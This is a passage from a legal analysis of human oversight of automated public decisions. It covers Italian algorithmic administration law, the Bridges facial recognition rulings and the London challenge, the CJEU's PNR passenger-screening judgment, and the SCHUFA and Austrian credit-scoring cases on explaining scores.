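The Council of State was less clear about what the human has to do. In April it praised the absence of human intervention in sorting large numbers of applications. In December it repeated that authorities should generally welcome programs that lead directly to a decision, and it also referred to people setting up or controlling the tool before, during or after its operation. So an official probably does not have to approve every assignment. But someone who only wrote the specifications could not refute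 a particular result, so the principle seems to require at least that an official can reopen a case and change the result.

The affected teacher may be the only person who knows that a case needs reopening. Nicotra and Varone (2019), commenting on the April judgment, consider both participation and transparency essential to a lawful procedure. The December judgment gave participation less weight, as the judges declined to apply some rules of Italy's 1990 law on administrative procedure to algorithms, including the duty to notify people when a procedure begins. The lack of notice matters little where teachers have already filled in an application, but more where an authority starts the procedure itself, for instance by flagging someone for a tax inspection.

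### Trained models

The conditions fit a program whose rules people have written. The Council of State reasoned in April that software has no discretion, so its designers must settle in advance what happens in every possible case, "even the most improbable". A trained model also produces an answer for the improbable case, but nobody decided that answer in advance. The judges mentioned deep learning only briefly, as a technique that particularly calls for constant testing and updating. In December the Council of State saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, but it did not explain how an authority would make a rule that a model had learned knowable.

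An authority can readily disclose most items on the April list, such as who trained a model, by what method and on which data. The priorities are harder. In the hiring program, an instruction to compare scores first sets a priority that anyone can check against the statute. In a large neural network, the priorities result from millions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule. Shapley values could estimate how much each factor contributed to one teacher's result, but they would not show whether the model treats all teachers in her position alike, as a legal rule must.

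A rule that a computer learned from data could still meet the conditions, as long as people can read it. For example, an official can read out the branches of a small decision tree and compare them with the law. TAR Lazio suggested a similar test in 2017. It said that whether an authority may automate a decision might depend less on how much discretion the decision involves than on the scientific question of whether the reasoning can be reconstructed. *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (Iorio, 2026) likewise argues that when an AI system determines the content of a decision, the logical and legal reasoning must always remain identifiable.

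Applied strictly, this would stop public bodies from using most neural networks to determine decisions. They could still use them for preparatory work such as finding documents, or for predictions that an official can test against other evidence. The EU's Court of Justice has since taken a similarly cautious view of self-learning systems in airline passenger screening. An authority might offer thorough testing instead of a readable rule. Error rates and comparisons between groups would help with non-discrimination and help an official judge how far to trust the model, but they would not translate the model into a legal rule.

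### Law 132/2025

Italy's Parliament adopted its own rules in September 2025 with Law 132/2025, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*. Under Article 14, public bodies that use AI must ensure that the people affected can know how it works and trace its use. AI may only support a decision, while a person keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible for the result. Public bodies must also train their staff and take technical and organisational measures, all within their existing budgets. Article 15 reserves to judges every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence.

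Article 14 of Law 132/2025 is stricter on human involvement than the Council of State, which had encouraged full automation of routine procedures. But the law takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, which is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. The teacher assignment software may therefore fall outside the law, and the court's principles would then still govern it.

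Article 14 is much less specific about disclosure. It uses the court's word, *conoscibilità* (knowability), but does not mention authors, priorities, data or a translation into legal terms. Judges could interpret the word to include the 2019 list. An authority would probably object that Article 3 rules out any new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. The judges could answer that the obligations are not new, because they already applied to every algorithm that a public body used.

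The article also provides for knowability for the people affected, but it does not explicitly require the responsible official to understand the system. Training may help, but she will not learn from a general AI course how a particular program ranks teachers. Without that information, making her solely responsible mainly determines who takes the blame.

A decree implementing the law addresses this more directly for employment. The government sent a draft to parliament in July 2026 (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026) and gave the decree final approval on 4 August (Italpress, *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA*, 2026). Under Article 40 of the draft, employers may not hire, discipline or dismiss people, or change their terms of employment, based solely on automated processing by AI. A person must make the final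 decision, and must be able to re-examine the premises of the system's assessment and depart from its result. Workers can ask for an intelligible explanation of the part AI played and the main parameters it used.

A manager cannot re-examine premises she does not know, so the draft makes her access to information part of the human role. However, the government's explanatory report mentions a duty to give adequate reasons only when she departs from the system's result, not when she follows it. Unless the worker asks for an explanation, agreeing with the system is therefore less work than disagreeing, which is the incentive Galetta and Hofmann warned about.

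## Police facial recognition in South Wales

Under the Italian draft decree, a manager must be able to re-examine an AI system's assessment of an individual worker. South Wales Police relied on a similar check when it began scanning crowds with live facial recognition in 2017. Whenever the software matched two faces, an officer compared them before anyone approached the person in the street. The High Court accepted this check as a failsafe against bias in the software, but the Court of Appeal held that the force still had to find out whether the software was biased.

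The force called the system AFR Locate and ran it on NeoFace Watch, a commercial program from the technology company NEC. As the High Court's *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019) explains, it worked in stages:

1. Officers compiled a watchlist for each deployment, mainly from custody photographs, and the software turned each face into a set of measurements.
2. Cameras on police vans or poles filmed the people passing, and the software took the same measurements from up to 50 faces a second.
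3. The software compared each passing face with the watchlist and gave each comparison a similarity score.
4. If a score exceeded a set threshold, the software issued an alert.
5. An operator, who was a police officer, looked at the two images and either dismissed the alert or told officers nearby.
6. Those officers made their own assessment and intervened only if they thought the match might be right.

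If a face produced no alert, the software deleted its measurements at once and no officer saw them.

The manufacturer suggests a threshold, but the police can change it. Lowering it produces more false alerts, while raising it makes the system miss more of the people the police are looking for. The force's own procedure said that false alerts should not exceed 1 in 1,000. If that limit is applied per face scanned, it would allow about 21 false alerts at a rugby international where the cameras scanned some 21,500 faces.

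The force deployed the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. An officer, Dominic Edgell, reviewed roughly the first year and counted 290 alerts, 82 correct and 208 false. The software rarely flagged any given passer-by wrongly, but more than 70% of its alerts were false because very few people in a crowd are on a watchlist. Without the operator, officers would mostly have stopped the wrong people.

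Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the force over two deployments. The first was in a shopping street in December 2017, with 919 people on the watchlists. The software issued ten alerts, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. Officers did not intervene in one of the two false matches, which implies that the operator failed to reject the other. The second deployment, in March 2018, was outside a defence exhibition where Bridges was protesting. The only alert correctly identified a woman who had made a bomb hoax about the same event a year earlier, and officers took no further action.

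Bridges was not on any watchlist and no officer spoke to him. The force had announced its deployments on social media, put up large notices and handed out cards, but he said he had seen none of these before he was close to the van. The force had deleted the data, so it could not check whether the cameras had scanned him, but it accepted that they had, so that the courts could decide the legal questions.

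### The High Court's reliance on the operator

Two High Court judges agreed with Bridges that scanning a face interferes with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, even if the software deletes the data a moment later. But they dismissed his whole claim in September 2019. They found that data protection law, a government code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies regulated the system well enough, and that its use was proportionate. The system had led to arrests or other outcomes in 37 cases where the police had been unable to find the person by existing methods.

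The human check supported this conclusion. The judges called it "an important safeguard" and considered it important that the government's code required human intervention before any adverse action. On proportionality, they relied instead on the absence of human review for people like Bridges who produced no alert, whose data no officer ever saw. These points are consistent because a person looked only at the few people the software flagged.

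The operator's check mattered most to Bridges's claim under the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" in their work to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges argued that the force had never considered whether the software produced more false matches for women or people from ethnic minorities. The judges saw "an air of unreality" in this argument because there was no firm evidence that the software did so. They added that if the force considered investigating further, it should bear in mind the "important failsafe" of the operator. They also noted that Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, had not said how far an operator could correct any bias.

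Jain could hardly have said whether the software was biased, since he had no access to the data on which NEC had trained it. The judges counted the lack of evidence in the force's favour, although the force had chosen to use a program it could not examine.

### Who was on the list and where the cameras went

In August 2020, the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* reversed the earlier ruling on three of Bridges's five grounds. On the first, it held that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. One of the force's documents allowed it to list people wanted for an offence or on a warrant, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The last category could cover anyone who interested the police. For location, the force could only point to a statement that it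 had used the system at all types of event, which did not limit where it could use the cameras.

The operator could not have corrected this, because her task was to decide whether the person in the street was the person on the watchlist. She would have confirmed a match just as readily if that person should never have been listed.

The second successful ground concerned the data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation must identify the risks to people's rights before it starts high-risk processing. The force had wrongly assumed in its assessment that the system complied with Article 8, so it had failed to deal with the risks that came from officers' wide discretion.

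The judges rejected the argument that the deployments were disproportionate. They said the effect on Bridges was negligible and carried no more weight because thousands of other people had experienced the same. They also stressed that the rules had to require the immediate deletion of unmatched data, not merely describe it as current practice.

### The equality duty and NEC's confidential data

Bridges complained that South Wales Police did not know whether NeoFace Watch was biased. He did not allege that it was, and the Court of Appeal did not find that it was. The High Court had treated the lack of evidence of bias as an answer to his complaint. The appeal judges called this putting "the cart before the horse", because the public sector equality duty exists to make public bodies look for such evidence. A public body must take reasonable steps to find out how a policy may affect different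 groups, must keep doing so for as long as the policy lasts, and cannot delegate the task. The force argued that it was only running a trial, but this did not help its case, because a public body most needs to learn about a system's effects during a trial.

The first of the force's three answers was that a human operator checked each match. The judges replied that the duty concerns the process by which an authority informs itself, so a check after each match does not discharge it. They added that people make mistakes too, and that English judges have long had to warn juries about how often honest witnesses misidentify strangers. The check also did not address Bridges's complaint that the force had not obtained information about possible bias.

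The second answer was a statement from Paul Roberts, who worked for the NEC group. He said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up and sources were commercially sensitive. Jain responded that this was not enough to show that the software was unbiased, which would require a thorough evaluation of the data's make-up. The judges did not decide which expert was right. They pointed out that the force had obtained the statement only because Bridges had sued, and that it had never tried to satisfy itself about bias "either directly or by way of independent verification". NEC's wish for confidentiality "may be understandable", they said, but it did not enable a public authority to perform its own duty.

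As in the Houston teachers' case, the company kept its secrets and the public body bore the legal consequences of relying on them. Police forces could therefore ask about bias before signing future contracts, when vendors have the most reason to cooperate. The equality duty is also stricter about such inquiries than the *Tameside* duty, which an authority breaches only if its failure to inquire was irrational.

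Under the ruling, an authority that has rigorously considered the effects on different groups can decide how much weight to give them, although separate rules prohibit actual discrimination. The duty required the force to inform itself, but gave people whom officers stopped no right to learn why the software had matched their faces. The court granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, and left it free to resume using facial recognition with better rules and proper inquiries.

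### Patterns that single matches cannot show

The force's third answer was Edgell's review of the 290 alerts, from which he concluded that he had seen no bias. His figures for men and women were:

| | Alerts | Correct | False | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

Edgell attributed many of the women's false alerts to two people on the watchlists whose features were so common that the software kept matching them to others. That may be right, but neither his explanation nor the figures could show whether the software was biased, because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past. If women made up half the crowd, a woman was about a third less likely than a man to set off a false alert, but if they made up a quarter, she was twice as likely. The percentages in the last column don't help either, since they depend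 on how many wanted men and women were there.

The figures on ethnicity were even less informative, because Edgell classed 98.5 per cent of the people in false alerts as "white north European", which left about three false alerts for everyone else.

The Court of Appeal accepted that the force could not supply the missing numbers because it deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert. This protected their privacy but also removed the information needed to measure bias in the street.

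An operator has even less information than Edgell had. Suppose that 10,000 white people and 1,000 black people walk past the cameras, that none of them is on the watchlist, and that the software wrongly flags ten from each group. A black passer-by is then ten times as likely to be flagged. The operator sees 20 pairs of similar faces, half of them involving black people, and each pair looks like an ordinary mistake. She might suspect a pattern after many shifts, and researchers have tested whether reviewers notice bias, but her screen doesn't show how many people from each group passed without an alert. She also doesn't see the wanted people whom the software failed to recognise.

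Her check can reduce the harm without making it more equal. If she correctly rejects eight of the ten false alerts in each group, officers stop four innocent people instead of 20, but a black passer-by is still ten times as likely as a white one to be wrongly stopped. To remove the difference, she would have to reject 98 per cent of the false alerts about black people and 80 per cent of those about white people. She has no reason to try this unless someone has told her about the bias, and even if she wanted to, she would be no better at telling faces apart.

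Someone therefore has to test the software on people whose identity and ethnicity are known, including those who produce no alert. This does not require the vendor's training data. The National Physical Laboratory ran such a test for the South Wales and London forces. In 2023 it reported no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at higher thresholds, but more false matches for black people at lower ones. A force can use this result to choose its threshold, which an operator could not achieve by being careful.

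### Shaun Thompson's challenge in London

On 23 February 2024, London's Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, near London Bridge. Thompson was not on the watchlist, but facial recognition software had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Human review may not catch such errors, because a resemblance close enough to mislead the software may also mislead an officer comparing photographs.

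Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's September 2024 policy in court, rather than the stop itself. They argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom they used the cameras. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as major events, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be there. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment. The judges concluded that the policy had corrected the defects in the South Wales rules.

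The claimants did not rely on the equality duty, so the ruling leaves the Court of Appeal's decision on undisclosed software intact and does not decide whether the London force has met that duty. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the judges as saying that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* criticises the judges for defining their inquiry so narrowly that the police were almost bound to win. But the claimants did much of the narrowing themselves by also accepting that the police had the power to use the technology and not arguing that the policy was disproportionate.

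Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, on the day of the judgment, that an appeal would follow. News outlets had not reported a ruling on an appeal by late November 2026.

Parliament has not passed a statute specifically on live facial recognition. The Home Office revised the surveillance camera code in 2021, after the *Bridges* ruling, and opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025. Meanwhile, the Metropolitan Police has expanded its use of the technology. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, that led to 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people, but this figure does not measure false alerts or how they were distributed across different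 groups. The force then announced fixed cameras for Soho and the West End, while Big Brother Watch urged it to stop until Parliament had legislated.

In November 2026 the force also began a six-month trial of facial recognition on 100 officers' mobile devices (Privacy International, 2026). In South Wales, an operator compared the images and a second officer decided whether to approach the person. An officer who scans someone's face on the spot may have to do both, and will already have a reason to suspect that person before the software returns a match.

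## Airline passenger screening in the European Union

In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) allowed software screening of airline passengers to continue, on conditions meant to ensure that officials can understand a match well enough to reject it. When the software flags a passenger, the official who checks the result may have only a booking and the rule it fits. This can be harder to check than a facial recognition alert, for which a police officer can compare two photographs.

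The screening is based on *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the PNR Directive. PNR stands for passenger name record, the file an airline keeps on each booking. Airlines must send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in the member state where the flight lands or takes off. The duty covers everyone flying into or out of the EU, not only suspects, and member states may extend it to flights within the EU. Similar rules have applied to Iceland and Switzerland since 1 December 2026, as Nandkeolyar (2026) reports in *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland*.

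A record lists the passenger's name, contact details, travel dates, route, means of payment and baggage, and the other people on the same booking. The directive prohibits units from processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health and similar characteristics. Even without such data, a series of bookings can show whom someone travels with and how much money they have.

The unit's software compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects, such as stolen passports. It can also compare the record with "pre-determined criteria", which describe how offenders tend to travel. The European Commission (2020) gave examples in a review of the directive: a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers have used, a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose, or luggage that does not suit the length of the stay. One passenger, who was unknown to the police, matched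 criteria that a unit had created after the arrest of other smugglers. The passenger was carrying four kilograms of heroin.

If the software finds a match, an official in the unit must review it individually. The official may then pass the passenger's details to the police or another competent authority, which decides whether to question, search or arrest the person. That authority may not base a decision that seriously affects someone solely on the automated result.

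### Five wrong matches out of six

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the law implementing the directive. That court referred the case to the CJEU, whose *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) found that the directive seriously interfered with privacy and data protection, but upheld it by reading many of its provisions narrowly. For example, member states may screen all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, they must limit screening to particular routes or airports.

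The judges acknowledged that the software was often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, they noted, individual review showed that at least five out of six people it had flagged were incorrect matches. The European Commission's percentages, converted here into numbers per million passengers, show how much work this created:

| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
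| Passed on after review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Rejected after review | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share rejected | 84% | 81% |

"At least five out of six" is therefore slightly too high for 2019, but the difference hardly matters to a reviewer. Checking 5,900 matches at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,000 hours, and airlines send the records only one or two days before departure. If tired reviewers failed to reject a quarter of the wrong matches, they would send the police another 1,200 people, more than the 1,100 who were passed on after a proper check.

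Careless overrides did more harm than good in the earlier hypothetical example, where the system was right nine times out of ten. Here the software is usually wrong, so a reviewer who rejected every match without looking would reduce the errors from 4,800 to 1,100. But the screening would then be useless, because the remaining errors would include every real offender. Counting errors therefore cannot show whether the review works.

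The figures also record only what reviewers decided. Some of the 1,100 people were probably innocent, and some of those the reviewers rejected may have been offenders. A unit would have to follow up both groups to find out.

Even with better software, wrong matches would probably far outnumber correct ones, because very few passengers are terrorists or serious criminals. Suppose ten passengers in a million are, and the criteria catch nine of them while wrongly flagging 0.5 per cent of everyone else. The reviewer would receive nine correct matches and about 5,000 wrong ones. Halving the rate of wrong matches would still leave about 280 for each correct one. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula criticise the CJEU for not addressing this problem or saying how many wrong matches would be too many.

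The CJEU held that false matches limited the system's usefulness but did not make it unsuitable, because it had already identified dangerous passengers. The court added that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. The High Court in Cardiff had also relied on a human check, but without asking what information the operator needed. The CJEU specified what the check must involve.

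### The conditions for human review

Reviewers must follow clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. They may not pass on a match if it gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion or if they have reason to think it is discriminatory. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's result.

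The CJEU left it to member states to write the criteria for review, and Thönnes and Vavoula complain that it gave them little guidance. The review criteria would have to differ between the two comparisons. If the software has matched a passenger's name to a wanted person, the reviewer can compare birth dates and passport numbers. If a booking fits a pattern, such as paying in cash and taking a long route, the software has usually made no factual mistake, and the reviewer has to judge whether the behaviour is suspicious. To do that, she needs to know why investigators chose the pattern and what innocent explanations are common. The court helped by requiring the software's criteria to include both incriminating and exonerating circumstances.

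The directive lets the software search "relevant databases", which might have included the files of intelligence agencies. The CJEU also restricted this to databases of people and objects that authorities are looking for or have issued an alert about, so a reviewer at least knows what kind of information a match is based on.

Units must keep records of all screening, including the human reviews. These records matter most for detecting discrimination. The judges expected reviewers to exclude discriminatory results, but a reviewer who sees one match at a time can't detect a pattern of bias any better than the operator in Cardiff could. An inspector with thousands of recorded matches has a better chance. The judges therefore held that each unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and that the national supervisory authority may examine them.

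The directive's ban on discriminatory criteria was not enough on its own. By 2020 every member state had written the duty of human review into law, but the European Commission found that four had failed to transpose the ban correctly.

The authorities must also give the people affected enough of a general understanding of the criteria and the software to make an informed choice about going to court. But they need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage, since smugglers could use them to avoid detection. If someone sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The claimant must be able to do the same, except where state security is at risk.

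Suppose customs officers search a woman because her late cash booking fitted a pattern. The authority might tell her that software compares routes, payments and booking times with patterns from past investigations, and that an official confirmed the match. She would not learn which pattern she fitted. But if officers search her on every trip and she suspects that her ethnic origin is the reason, she knows enough to bring a claim. A judge can then read the criteria, which Loomis's judge could not do with COMPAS.

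The weakness is that she may not know that software was involved in the search. Thönnes and Vavoula infer from the judgment that authorities must notify people of confirmed matches, but they point out that neither the directive nor most national laws expressly require this.

### Criteria that change themselves

In the judgment's most discussed passage, the CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems, meaning machine learning that can change how it assesses passengers, especially the criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review".

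The court then gave a second reason, which does not depend on that word. Because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a match. Individual review could then become pointless, and passengers could lose their right to an effective remedy in court, particularly when trying to show that a result was discriminatory. The judges took this reasoning from their Advocate General, the independent adviser who gives an opinion before the court rules. According to EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, he stressed that human review is effective only if it is possible to understand why the algorithm found a match. This reasoning applies the general argument about oversight and disclosure, and makes the reviewer's need for an explanation a reason to restrict the technology.

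A reviewer can check a flagged passenger more easily when she knows what triggered the flag. If a rule flags late cash bookings on roundabout routes, she can open the record and see that the passenger bought the ticket late because an airline had cancelled his earlier flight. With only a neural network's score of 0.93, she wouldn't know which part of the same record to question.

The reviewing officer could ignore the score and investigate the passenger afresh. That might work for a few passengers but hardly for thousands, and she would have to rely on her own idea of what a smuggler looks like. Thönnes and Vavoula cite research on "selective adherence", the tendency to accept an algorithm's advice when it agrees with one's prejudices. An unexplained score makes this easier because it comes with no reasons that could contradict the prejudice.

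The passage is hard to apply because its two reasons do not cover the same systems:

| System | Excluded by the word "pre-determined"? | Too opaque to review? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that officials wrote | No | No |
| A pattern that machine learning found and officials adopted as a readable rule | Probably not | No |
| A neural network that developers trained once and then fixed | Unclear | Usually |
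| A simple points score that keeps adjusting its own weights | Yes | Only if nobody records the weights |

The judges also described opacity as a feature of AI in general, which overlooks readable models such as small decision trees.

Scholars disagree about what the passage prohibits. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, reads it as effectively a ban on machine learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes it more cautiously as meant to limit the use of self-learning algorithms in developing the criteria. Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), finds the passage ambiguous and thinks it permits machine learning under very strict conditions.

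Gerards's reading fits the wording best, since the judges excluded systems that change without human review and did not mention models that officials have tested and then left unchanged. But a reviewer must still be able to understand a match from such a model, and a court must be able to examine its criteria. Most large neural networks would not meet these requirements, so for them the result is close to the ban that Kuşkonmaz describes.

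Gerards also doubts that the human check prevents discrimination. The judges allowed units to base criteria on the kinds of conduct that experienced officers associate with crime. That experience can contain stereotypes too, so one risk of discrimination may replace another. She expects more protection from the records, the clear rules for review and the access for courts and supervisors. Her argument is persuasive on discrimination, but the individual check is still the only safeguard that can spare a passenger a search before it happens.

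### Beyond passenger data

One argument for confining the exclusion to passenger data is that few other laws use the word "pre-determined". Another is that the EU's later AI Act assumes that authorities may use trained models in policing and border control, subject to its own rules on human oversight. The argument for applying the exclusion more widely is that the right to an effective remedy, in Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, applies wherever authorities act under EU law. A match that nobody can explain is just as hard to challenge when a different statute authorised the software.

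Courts have since adopted the concern without imposing a general ban. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cited the passage when it struck down two states' rules on automated police data analysis. It warned that the results of self-learning systems could become hard to trace and that the state could lose control over them, but it did not prohibit such systems outright. In 2025, the CJEU confirmed a right to learn how an automated credit assessment was made, also without excluding any type of model.

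In the second part of their article, Thönnes and Vavoula apply the judgment to a proposed EU law under which courts could order messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material. Detecting unknown images would require self-learning software, and the 2023 version of the proposal gave neither supervisors nor affected users access to the source code. They also object that the proposal contained no precise rules for human review and required a new EU centre only to discard "manifestly unfounded" reports.

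The closest parallel to passenger screening is ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, which checks visitors who do not need a visa. Its software compares each application with indicators of security, migration and epidemic risks. A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, verifies any match and sends it to a national unit, which assesses the risk. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that national officials will know enough about rules written at Frontex to question a match. *Will AI "Subtly" Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?* likewise warns that caseworkers may gradually stop questioning the recommendations.

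It also matters who writes the rules for reviewers. The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden held that the German parliament had to amend the country's passenger data law to put the CJEU's conditions into practice, and could not leave this entirely to the Passenger Information Unit. Thönnes and Vavoula would apply the same principle to ETIAS, whose regulation requires national units to "assess" a risk but does not specify how. The standard form for refusing a traveller has a box for the official's reasons, but the rules do not specify how detailed they must be.

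## Credit scoring in Germany and Austria

The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden sent the CJEU its first case on Article 22 of the GDPR, a dispute over a credit score. In consumer credit, a credit agency often calculates the score and a bank acts on it. A customer who asks both for an explanation may not get one, because the agency can say that it decided nothing and the bank can say that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

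### SCHUFA and the refused loan

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, predicts how likely people are to pay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group did. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the agency holds records on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 credit inquiries a day.

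In July 2018 a woman whom the courts call OQ applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent, which counted as a "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA had no record of OQ missing any payments. If the score expressed the probability that she would repay, SCHUFA expected about 14 in every 100 borrowers like her to default.

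OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner found no breach, so OQ went to the court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

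In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU rejected the argument that only the bank had made a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure", and Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone even without changing their legal position. The court considered the term broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.

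The score also had to affect OQ significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The effect was therefore significant even though SCHUFA had never handled her application. The requirement of solely automated processing caused little difficulty because the CJEU looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at what the bank did afterwards. The agency's decision therefore remains solely automated even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

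The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision, so OQ could not demand information from it about the score's logic. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally doesn't have that information. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

Because the score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. The CJEU confirmed Levitina's reading that the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. The only German statute that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring regulated the use of scores but not their calculation, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with the GDPR. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but held that any authorising law must at least let people obtain human intervention, express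 their view and challenge the decision. People therefore have the same minimum rights whether a decision is based on a statute, a contract or consent.

### What "draws strongly" requires

The ruling covers a score only if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Elsewhere in the judgment, the CJEU wrote that the score must play "a determining role", which sounds more demanding. It defined neither phrase and relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings about how banks use scores, so other courts have to work out what counts as proof of such reliance.

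A high refusal rate among people with low scores is not enough by itself, because they may also have low incomes. Suppose that two banks each refuse 950 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants, and that both refuse everyone who fails their other tests, such as a minimum income. The figures are invented:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 950 | 950 |
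| Failed the bank's other tests | 940 | 400 |
| Refused despite passing the other tests | 10 | 550 |

Both banks refuse almost all applicants with low scores. But at Bank A the score can account for at most ten refusals, because the bank would have refused the other applicants anyway. Bank B refuses 550 of the 600 people who pass its other tests, which is good evidence that the score determines the outcome. A court would therefore learn most from the bank's written lending rules and from cases where an applicant has a low score but sound finances, or the reverse, but the bank has this evidence and the customer doesn't.

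German courts have disagreed about who must prove that a SCHUFA score determined a third party's decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviews the case law before the final judgment in OQ's case. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score had a determining influence because SCHUFA is central to the credit market and companies pay for its scores. It left SCHUFA to prove otherwise. The regional court in Leipzig considered an abstract risk of such influence enough. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof that the score had determined the particular refusal, noting that the law requires lenders to consider other factors such as income and assets.

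That last argument is weak, because a bank can consider an applicant's income as the law requires and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The Bayreuth approach makes more sense for small loans that banks process in bulk, where an employee has little time to look beyond the score. The court accepted that other factors may matter more in large loans, so a mortgage applicant might reasonably have to show more.

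Someone who sues SCHUFA for damages normally has to prove her case, whereas a data protection authority can demand information from the companies. OQ had complained to the authority, and TeamBank told it that the bank requested a SCHUFA score for every credit application.

In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot points out that a score may be a decision when one bank buys it but not when another does. An agency has to tell people about automated decision-making before it processes their data, but at that point it can't know how buyers will use the score. Genicot suggests treating all agency scores as decisions. He also cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them, however buyers use the scores. Under a rule like that, customers wouldn't have to argue about a bank's internal practice.

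The present test gives banks a reason to describe the score as one factor among several. PayTechLaw advises companies that don't want the score to play a determining role to document an overall assessment, possibly with human involvement. If the assessment is genuine, an employee will approve some low-scoring applicants. But those the bank still refuses may lose their right to an explanation of the score, even if a better score would have got them approved. The SCHUFA ruling stops companies from avoiding the duty to explain by splitting the work between a scoring agency and a bank, but not by adding a person with some real influence over the decision.

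### A phone contract for ten euros a month

After the SCHUFA ruling, it was clearer who had to explain a credit score than what the explanation had to contain. The question of content arose in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient.

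The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had breached the GDPR by not explaining enough, or at least by not justifying its failure to do so. The agency had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, which did not allow her to understand her score.

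The judgment became final, but CK received nothing more because the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the agency had already done enough. She challenged this decision in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert concluded that CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year so that she could check all this.

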